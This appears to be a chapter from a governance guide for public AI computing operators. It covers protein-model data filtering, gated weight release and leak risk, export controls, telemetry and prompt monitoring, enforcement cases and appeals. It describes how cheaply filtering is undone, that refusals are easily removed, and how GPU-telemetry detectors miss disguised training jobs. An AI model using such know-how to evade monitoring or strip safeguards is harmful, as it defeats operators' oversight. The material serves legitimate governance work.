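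Data filtering might seem more promising in biology, because viral proteins are easier to separate from other proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They compared versions of ESM-2, a protein model design, trained with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

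Removing the data mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. In the largest model, the score for predicting mutations in these proteins fell by 0.124, on a scale similar to the one used for Evo 2, while the score for other proteins hardly changed. The effect was larger in larger models. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, while filtered models improved only about 36 percent as much.

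The loss was uneven, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the decline in how well the largest model represented viral proteins, and its predictions for some other families barely changed. An operator that saw only the average might believe that a filter had reduced the model's ability to handle a dangerous virus when it had had almost no effect.

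The filter was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, which cost between $47 and $79 in computing even for the largest model. They calculate that reversing a similar filter in an earlier study's 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100. Yet filtering has so far resisted tampering better than any other safeguard for open models. Refusals that developers add after the main training are much easier to remove.

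Those low prices apply only if the person has the missing data and knows how to train a model. In Request A, the viral sequences are public, so leaving them out would offer little protection, and would also defeat the purpose of a model about viruses. But the partner laboratory's antibody measurements are unpublished. If the team trained a version without them, someone who downloaded it couldn't restore the missing ability for $80, because they would first have to steal the measurements or make their own in a laboratory.

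Removing data from the training set protects best when nobody else has the data. The team should train the version without that data from scratch, because one adapted from the full model could retain part of what it learned. A protein model is usually small enough to train twice, but doing this with a large language model would be very expensive. Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative in which developers confine the hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and remove those weights before release. This gives them a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

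### Choosing who gets a copy

Gated weights go only to approved recipients who accept conditions. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model this way to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public message board, where anyone could download them.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, in a scientific journal without publishing the code. Many scientists complained that they couldn't check the work. In November 2024, the company published the code and offered the weights to academics on request, for noncommercial use only. That same month, an MIT-led group published Boltz-1, an open model with similar accuracy. DeepMind's restrictions still limited who could use AlphaFold 3, but people without access to it could now use Boltz-1 for similar predictions.

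LLaMA's leak was unsurprising given how many people had copies. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance that none of 50 recipients leaks them is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent. With 200 recipients, it is about 87 percent.

| Recipients | 0.1% risk each | 1% risk each | 5% risk each |
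|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | More than 99.9% |

Nobody knows the true risk per recipient, and the table shows how much the overall chance of a leak depends on it. The risk per recipient depends on what counts as a recipient. If five members of a research group have copies, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the group's risk is about 5 percent. Risk also builds up over time. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, 50 recipients who keep them for three years have a 78 percent chance of at least one leak.

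Many recipients could use the same insecure storage service, so their risks may not be independent. If one failure tends to expose several copies at once, the chance of at least one leak is lower than in the table, but an attacker who finds that failure can reach all of those copies. The operator also may not notice a leak. Whoever took LLaMA posted it publicly, but a thief who wanted to use a model of viruses would have no reason to announce the theft.

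If leaking a model would be very harmful, the operator should give out almost no copies of the weights and offer hosted access instead. Giving copies to 200 approved recipients would mostly just delay a leak. If a leak would be merely regrettable, the operator could skip the approval process and publish the weights after a fixed delay, which would save researchers a lot of paperwork.

The license should name the people who may use the weights, forbid passing them on, require secure storage and set a date for deleting them. It won't stop someone planning a crime, but it gives an honest group a reason to keep the files off a shared drive. The operator could also make tiny, harmless changes to the weights in each recipient's copy so that it could trace a leak. Many leaks are careless and would leave these changes intact, though a careful thief could obscure them.

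### Finding every copy

A team that trains a model usually has more copies of the weights than it remembers. Training programs save the weights at intervals in case the machine fails, and a version saved near the end of training may be almost as capable as the final one. Other copies may be in backups, in a student's home directory, at the partner laboratory and with the safety testers. The operator has to list these copies, delete the unnecessary ones and restrict access to the rest before it can promise that the model is private.

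An operator that keeps a model's weights private should also limit how many predictions each user can download. A protein made of 1,000 amino acids has 19,000 possible single changes, because each position could hold any of 19 others. A hosted user could save the model's score for every change in a file smaller than a photograph. For that protein, the file would be nearly as useful as the weights, and someone could also use it to train an imitation of the model. For the same reasons, the team shouldn't publish the full list of scores as a supplement to its paper.

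### Export controls in December 2026

US export rules no longer have a category for the weights of advanced AI models. The Commerce Department created one, 4E091, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but never enforced the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes 4E091.

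The old category would not have covered a public release anyway. It exempted models with widely available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks".

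But the department can still act against a particular model. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that the company needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On June 30, Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

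The order came in a letter to one company. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreign user is an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls the department's claim of authority over an AI model novel. An operator can't know whether it will receive a similar letter about a model it holds.

If one did, the operator would have to quickly identify which users were foreign nationals, including students on US campuses. NAIRR applications already list team members' citizenship, which would help. The operator could close those users' accounts on a hosted model and tell recipients of gated weights to restrict their copies, but could do nothing useful about public weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason open models have so far escaped export restrictions.

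Before sending gated weights abroad or to a foreign national, the operator should ask an export-control specialist, usually at the home institution, whether any other rule applies. Other rules may still apply to a model of pathogens even though 4E091 has ended. The operator should keep a dated record of the answer, because this law has changed several times in two years.

Foreign export controls could limit which models operators can obtain. In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. If those rules covered open models, a US service such as the National Research Platform, which hosts a version of the Chinese model Kimi, might not be able to get the next version, though it would still have the copy it downloaded.

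Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. A public university that ordered a researcher not to publish a finished model might face a First Amendment challenge. A condition that the researcher had accepted in return for computing time would probably be easier to defend, though a lawyer should check the wording.

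### Should the operator release Request A's model?

Suppose the biologist's model correctly predicted most of the past variants in the first stage, and the committee released the rest of the computing time. The team has now finished and wants to publish the weights.

The best argument for publishing is that the operator can't foresee who will need the model. The next dangerous variant may appear in a country whose scientists don't know of the operator in San Diego, but they could download a public model immediately. A company unwilling to enter confidential vaccine designs on a university's computer could run the model on its own. Other researchers could also examine the model and find mistakes, which matters because a wrong prediction might lead a manufacturer to target the wrong mutation. Taxpayers paid for the computing, and NAIRR's rule favors release. Misuse would still require a laboratory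 and considerable skill.

Supporters of open models also argue that restrictions don't work. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world in minutes and that a US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. This is a strong objection to banning a model already in circulation. It would apply to Request A only once the team published the weights, because every copy is still on the operator's machine.

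The main argument for restricting the weights is that few people need the files themselves. Perhaps a few dozen vaccine makers and health agencies could act on the predictions, and most of them need answers to particular questions, which they can get through hosted access. Publishing the weights would add a smaller benefit for people the operator hasn't thought of, but it would also give the model to anyone who wanted a vaccine to fail. The second model that worried the committee's biosecurity specialist, one that predicts how well a virus spreads, could appear years after the release.

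The argument for restriction is stronger here, but only for the version trained on the partner's measurements. The case for openness is convincing for nearly everything else: the code, the method, the accuracy on past variants, and a version trained only on public sequences. Publishing these would let other scientists check most of the work.

The committee's record of the decision might look like this invented example:

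> The team may publish its code, its test results and a version of the model trained from scratch on public sequences. An outside group must first confirm that this version, even after further training on public data, predicts vaccine escape no better than models anyone can already download. The version trained on unpublished measurements stays on the operator's machine. Vaccine developers and health agencies may apply to use it, with a limit on how many predictions they can save. Up to three of them may have a copy on an offline computer if they show that hosted access would expose confidential designs. We will review this decision in 12 months, or sooner if another group publishes a comparable model or the partner laboratory decides to publish its measurements.

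If each copy of the weights has a 1 percent chance of leaking, three copies carry about a 3 percent chance of a leak. That risk is worth accepting if it gets a vaccine maker to use the model, but hard to justify if hosted access would be enough.

The condition about the partner laboratory is easy to overlook, but the partner could undo the committee's decision by publishing the measurements in a data table with its next paper. Anyone could then train the public version of the model on them, perhaps for less than $100, and the operator's restriction would protect very little. The partner has no agreement with the operator and may never have heard of the committee. Before the team trains on the data, the biologist should get the partner's written agreement to notify the operator before publishing.

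## Monitoring use, handling violations and hearing appeals

Once Request A, the biologist's protein model, is running, the operator has to notice if the team breaks the committee's conditions, for example by sharing the model with outsiders or by predicting how well a virus spreads without asking first. The operator can spot an outsider's login in ordinary computing records but can learn very little from them about what the team is predicting.

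### What the records contain

Computing centers keep records mainly to divide up machine time and catch intruders. ACCESS's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists users' internet addresses, connection times and the capacity they use among the records ACCESS keeps. ACCESS also gets storage totals from resource providers but does not collect or read research data. The providers can see more because the jobs run on their machines.

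| Record | What it helps staff notice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting records | A project using far more time than planned | What the job computed |
| Job and program names | A familiar scientific program | Whether the name is honest |
| Processor, memory and power readings | Whether a job is training a model | What the model is about |
| Network connections | A large file leaving, or contact with an unexpected site | What an encrypted file contains |
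| Prompts and outputs of a hosted model | The subject of the work | What the user means to do with the answers |

Job and program names are weak evidence of what a user is running. As Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) point out in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, users can call a job "my_job" and a program "a.out", and can reuse those names for anything. Their method instead uses the program file to compute a "fuzzy hash", a short code that is similar for similar files, so a new version of a program still resembles the old one. They tested it on 92 scientific applications installed at the University of Basel, including some that were not in the classifier's training data and that it had to label "unknown". Its F1 score, which combines how often its labels were right with how many cases it found, was about 90 percent.

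An operator could use this to notice when a project suddenly runs unfamiliar software, which may mean the work has changed or somebody has stolen an account. It would help less with AI because many AI projects run their code through the same Python program, so the file looks identical whether the model is for studying crop pests or viruses.

### Telling jobs apart from outside

Researchers can also identify programs by their effect on the hardware. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the electricity used by a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and tried to recognize 12 test programs from the readings. At best, 97 percent of their identifications were correct, and they found 95 percent of the runs they were looking for. They did not test the method on users who were trying to hide what they were running.

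Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used about 60 seconds of GPU readings to tell apart 26 types of neural network. Their best method was right 93 percent of the time on data from the middle of a job but only 82 percent on the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data.

Knowing whether a job is training a model or only running one is more useful to an operator. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Training takes more energy because the machine has to work out how to adjust the weights as well as produce an output. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate. On the hardest disguised jobs, its accuracy fell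 to between 43 and 87 percent when it had not seen the disguise before.

It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the harmless work. The test scored 30-second stretches, and a day has 2,880 of them. If staff got an alert for every flagged stretch, one harmless job on one GPU would produce about 88 false alarms a day on average. The operator should look at the whole job before anyone sends an email. It can also raise the threshold for an alert, as Rahman and Tajdari suggest a computing provider might, though it will then miss more misuse.

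### Why purpose is harder to infer than type

All of these methods identify what computation a machine is running, but the same computation can serve very different purposes. U-Net, one of the network types that Tang and colleagues could recognize, marks out regions in an image. It can outline a tumor in a scan or a tank in a satellite photograph, and the GPU's temperature would be about the same in both cases.

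Request A has the same problem. The team has permission to train a model, so the operator learns nothing from an alert that it is training one. If the team trained an unapproved second model to predict how well a virus spreads, the power readings could look the same as those from the approved work. More accurate classifiers wouldn't fix this, because the two models differ in their data and in what the team plans to do with the results.

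Such monitoring works better when the approval limits the type of work. If a project may query a model but not fine-tune it, a long stretch of training is a clear reason to ask questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector built for this kind of check. It learns only from examples of the declared work, so the operator doesn't need an example of every possible violation. It then scores each five-second stretch of a GPU's supply current by how much it differs from those examples.

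*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that training and running a model will leave less distinct traces as the two converge, which would make them harder to tell apart. An operator should treat an alert as a reason to look at a project, but never as enough to punish anyone.

### Reading prompts

Prompts are much better evidence of purpose, since a virologist's question will usually name the virus. But they are not conclusive, because the security group in Request B and a criminal could both ask a model to find the flaw in the same code.

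The prompts also record the biologist's unpublished ideas. The operator's staff work at a university that may employ a competitor, and a stolen log could contain findings that the committee wanted to keep private. Researchers who expect strangers to read their prompts may write vaguer ones or take their work elsewhere, which would leave the operator knowing less than before.

Public operators may also have to release their records. ACCESS tells users that it must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public access to federal records. An operator should ask its lawyers whether stored prompts could be subject to a similar request. Job names can also reveal ideas, because on some machines other users can see them in the queue. The biologist should therefore avoid names like "vaccine_escape_final".

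Hardware readings avoid most of this. Rahman and Tajdari's method doesn't access a project's weights, data or code, so an operator could use it on every project without learning any project's results.

A reasonable compromise is to have software check prompts as they arrive and save only those it flags. The operator would keep full logs for projects like Request A, whose approval depends on conditions that nobody can check otherwise, and delete them after perhaps 90 days. Two staff members would have to agree before either read a log, and the operator would tell the researcher afterwards unless that would spoil an investigation. This approach would miss a user who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. Catching that person would require keeping everyone's prompts for months, which seems excessive on a system where nearly all the work is harmless.

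### From a question to a decision

Most alerts have an ordinary explanation, such as a student running the wrong script, so the response should start gently and leave room for stricter measures. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Step | What the operator does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the researcher what the job is for | Reply due in two working days |
| Pause | Stops the job, or the account if necessary | At once if harm may be under way, otherwise if the reply is missing or doesn't add up |
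| Preserve records | Copies the logs, the job's files and the list of people with access | The same day |
| Inform | Tells the home institution and the sponsor what it knows | One working day after a pause |
| Decide | Has somebody who did not raise the alarm hear the researcher and write down the reasons | Ten working days after a pause |
| Restore or end access | Reopens the account, with or without new conditions, or closes it | The day of the decision |

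When waiting is dangerous, staff should act before querying the user. For example, they should cut the connection if somebody is copying restricted weights to an outside computer. If the user could delete the logs, staff should save them before sending the query.

Under the ACCESS acceptable-use policy, the organization that granted access, the principal investigator and the resource provider can each regulate, suspend or end a user's access, and users agree to follow their instructions. A user who violates the policy can lose access to both ACCESS's services and the providers' machines. A user whose profile contains false information can have all their allocations cancelled. ACCESS also reports illegal activity to the authorities.

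The policy does not match penalties to violations, so a student who misunderstands a rule and a professor who lies about a virus could lose the same access. An operator could publish a simple scale in which an honest mistake gets a warning, ignoring a condition ends the project, and lying ends the person's access to the whole system. Staff would still need some discretion, because a first mistake that leaks a dangerous model is worse than a third that wastes an afternoon of computing.

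### The researcher who mined bitcoins

One weekend in about 2013, staff at an NSF-funded supercomputing center noticed that a user's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. The center cut the connection at once and checked whether somebody had broken into the account. When staff contacted the user, he said he had started the processes for his research (NSF Office of Inspector General, *Closeout Memorandum*, 2021).

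The center also alerted the other NSF supercomputing centers. One of them found that the same user had been mining bitcoins, a digital currency earned by running heavy calculations. He had started the work from his home and office computers in another state. Both centers stopped everything running under his account and froze the accounts of his whole research group. His home institution then found that he had mined another digital currency, Litecoin, on its machines.

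One user of NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities generated about 78 bitcoins with computing that cost more than $152,000. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) valued the coins at $8,000 to $10,000. He told investigators that he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorized any tests. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him government-wide. Investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorized access for a criminal case. NSF proposed debarment, a longer ban, but eventually settled for his voluntary exclusion and community service.

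The centers did most things in a sensible order, and each had the power to stop work on its own machines without waiting for NSF. Sharing the alert mattered because the first center had seen only part of the activity. Freezing the whole group was reasonable while nobody knew who was involved, though an operator should restore each colleague's access as soon as the records show that person wasn't involved.

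But this case was easy to judge, because mining for profit breaks the rules whatever the motive. The centers only had to find out what the program did. If staff found the biologist running an unexpected model, they would still need a virologist to tell them whether it mattered, even after they knew what the model did.

### The halted laboratory at Fort Detrick

The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, studies Ebola and other deadly viruses for an NIH institute. A contractor, Laulima Government Solutions, runs it day to day, while a scientific steering committee directs the research, according to HigherGov's *NIAID High Containment Integrated Research Facility Fort Detrick, Frederick, MD (IRF-Frederick)*. This resembles the arrangement between an AI operator and its sponsor.

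An incident took place there on March 10, 2025. An anonymous health department official told Fox News that a researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The department stopped all research 50 days later, on April 29, and let in only essential staff. *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation in Demanding Answers on Research Pause* (Office of Rep. Sarah Elfreth, 2025) recounts the health secretary's testimony in May that a contractor may have come into contact with the Ebola virus and that the FBI was investigating.

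It is less certain who noticed the problem. The same official said the facility's director did not report the incident promptly. The DisInformation Chronicle, a partisan newsletter, credits the institute's new acting director with uncovering the violations on his first day. Both sources blame earlier leaders, so their accounts deserve some caution. If either is roughly right, people at the laboratory knew about a serious danger for weeks before anyone told the officials who eventually stopped the work.

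The researcher lost their job, and the department put the director on leave. Research was still on hold in June, when Maryland's members of Congress asked for a timeline. The stand-down had apparently ended by March 2026, but the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) was still asking in a letter when it had ended, what the FBI had found and which projects had been harmed. By then, the institute had moved the laboratory to a different division.

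Closing the whole laboratory was arguably justified. The official described another safety incident the previous November and blamed a poor safety culture, which firing one person would not fix. A computing operator might likewise stop all work if an administrator's account had leaked weights from several projects. But most of the laboratory's 168 staff presumably had nothing to do with a quarrel between two researchers, and closing it interrupted work on treatments for the diseases such laboratories are needed to study.

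The department's spokesman said the pause would last "until we can correct the safety culture at this facility". It is hard to tell when that has happened, so an operator that halts a whole system should publish specific conditions for restarting, such as new passwords and an outside check of every copy of the affected weights. It should also give its staff a way to report a danger directly to the sponsor, so that one reluctant manager can't delay the report for weeks.

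### An appeal that a researcher can use

Existing systems give researchers fairly little recourse. ACCESS's acceptable-use policy doesn't describe a way to challenge the loss of an account, and the 2026 federal policy on high-risk biology has no appeal step either. The miner had more procedural protection than most, because NSF had to send him a notice of proposed debarment and he was able to negotiate.

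An appeal is useful to the operator as well as the researcher. The staff who suspend an account have usually seen an alarming log and little else, and they may not want to admit a mistake. The following design is invented:

1. The operator gives written reasons with every refusal or suspension. It names the rule, the facts it relied on and anything the researcher could change.
2. The researcher has 30 days to appeal. Grounds include a factual error, a misread rule, a conflict of interest, and new evidence or a safer design.
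3. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision reads the whole file and talks to the researcher.
4. The reviewer decides within five working days for a suspension and 15 for a refusal. A suspension is more urgent because it interrupts work that somebody has already approved.
5. If the reviewer misses the deadline for a suspension, the researcher regains access to everything except the disputed work.

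The San Diego center should not ask its partner in Texas to review its decisions, because the two centers run NAIRR together. It could trade reviewers with Empire AI or a national laboratory, which would be a small burden if there are only a few appeals a year. The reviewer needs help from a specialist in the field who didn't advise the first committee.

The reviewer should be able to end a suspension outright if the facts behind it were wrong. If a request was refused as too dangerous, the reviewer should instead send it to a new group of specialists with a note on what the first group got wrong. Otherwise, one person could approve a project that five specialists thought too risky.

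Some reasons are hard to share. A supplier may have told the operator in confidence about a weakness in its model, or a full account of how staff noticed a violation might show others how to avoid detection. The reviewer should see everything, and the researcher should get at least a summary specific enough to answer. "Your account copied 40 gigabytes to an address outside the project" is specific enough and doesn't reveal much about the monitoring, while "security concerns" is too vague.

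A researcher who wins an appeal should also get back the lost time. If a mistaken suspension took two months of a 12-month allocation, the operator should extend the allocation by two months.

### Figures that show how well the screen works

To help outsiders check whether its process is careful and fair, an operator should publish each year how many requests it received, referred and refused, how many researchers appealed and won, how many projects it suspended, and how long each stage took. It should give the longest time for each stage as well as the median, since a short median can hide a nine-month wait for one biologist.

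The table below compares three invented operators that each received 800 requests. The last row shows how many of 20 planted hazardous applications each operator caught, which is the screening test suggested earlier.

| | Too strict | Too loose | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a committee | 160 | 4 | 20 |
| Refused | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Appealed | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Overturned | 12 | 0 | 0 |
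| Median working days for a referred request | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Test applications caught, out of 20 | 19 | 6 | 16 |

The strict operator catches nearly every test application, but it sends one request in five to a committee, and 60 percent of the researchers who appeal win. Many others probably had valid cases but didn't appeal. The loose operator's record looks better because it answers quickly and gets no complaints, but an operator that received no dangerous requests would have much the same record. Only the test applications show that the loose operator misses most dangerous requests.

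The third operator's figures are imprecise because they come from so few cases. It heard one appeal, so its overturn rate could only have been zero or 100 percent. Its screen caught 16 of 20 test applications, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Several operators could pool their results to get a better estimate.

Pooling refusal figures would also protect applicants' identities. If an operator refuses two projects in a year and publishes their fields and states, colleagues may guess who applied. But somebody should still check whether refusals fall mostly on small colleges or on researchers with foreign names, which the totals alone would not show.

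### An outside evaluator and a public register

The NAIRR Task Force's plan included an outside evaluator, rather than the operator, to judge how well the program was working. It also included a public register of projects so that anyone could see how the public computing resources were being used.

ACCESS already publishes much of what a register would contain, including each project's principal investigator, abstract, size, length and machines. A virologist who reads an abstract may spot a danger that the computing staff missed. For Request A, the entry could state that the project studies how viruses change and that the team may not release the full model. It shouldn't mention the partner laboratory's unpublished measurements, because a thief would then know where to look for them.

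A register of approved projects can't show whether the operator refuses too many applications. ACCESS's confidentiality rule covers even the fact that somebody applied. This spares applicants embarrassment, but it also means there is no public record of a wrongly refused project.

An evaluator could fill that gap by reading the refused applications in confidence. ACCESS's privacy rules already let authorized outsiders use application data to study how it awards time, provided they publish only anonymous summaries. The evaluator could also write the test applications, compare a sample of decisions with those of another operator, and check whether staff opened prompt logs only when the rules allowed it. The sponsor should choose and pay the evaluator, because an operator facing renewal would be tempted to hire a lenient one. The sponsor also has an interest in a favorable report, so the evaluator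 should be free to publish without approval from the sponsor or the operator.
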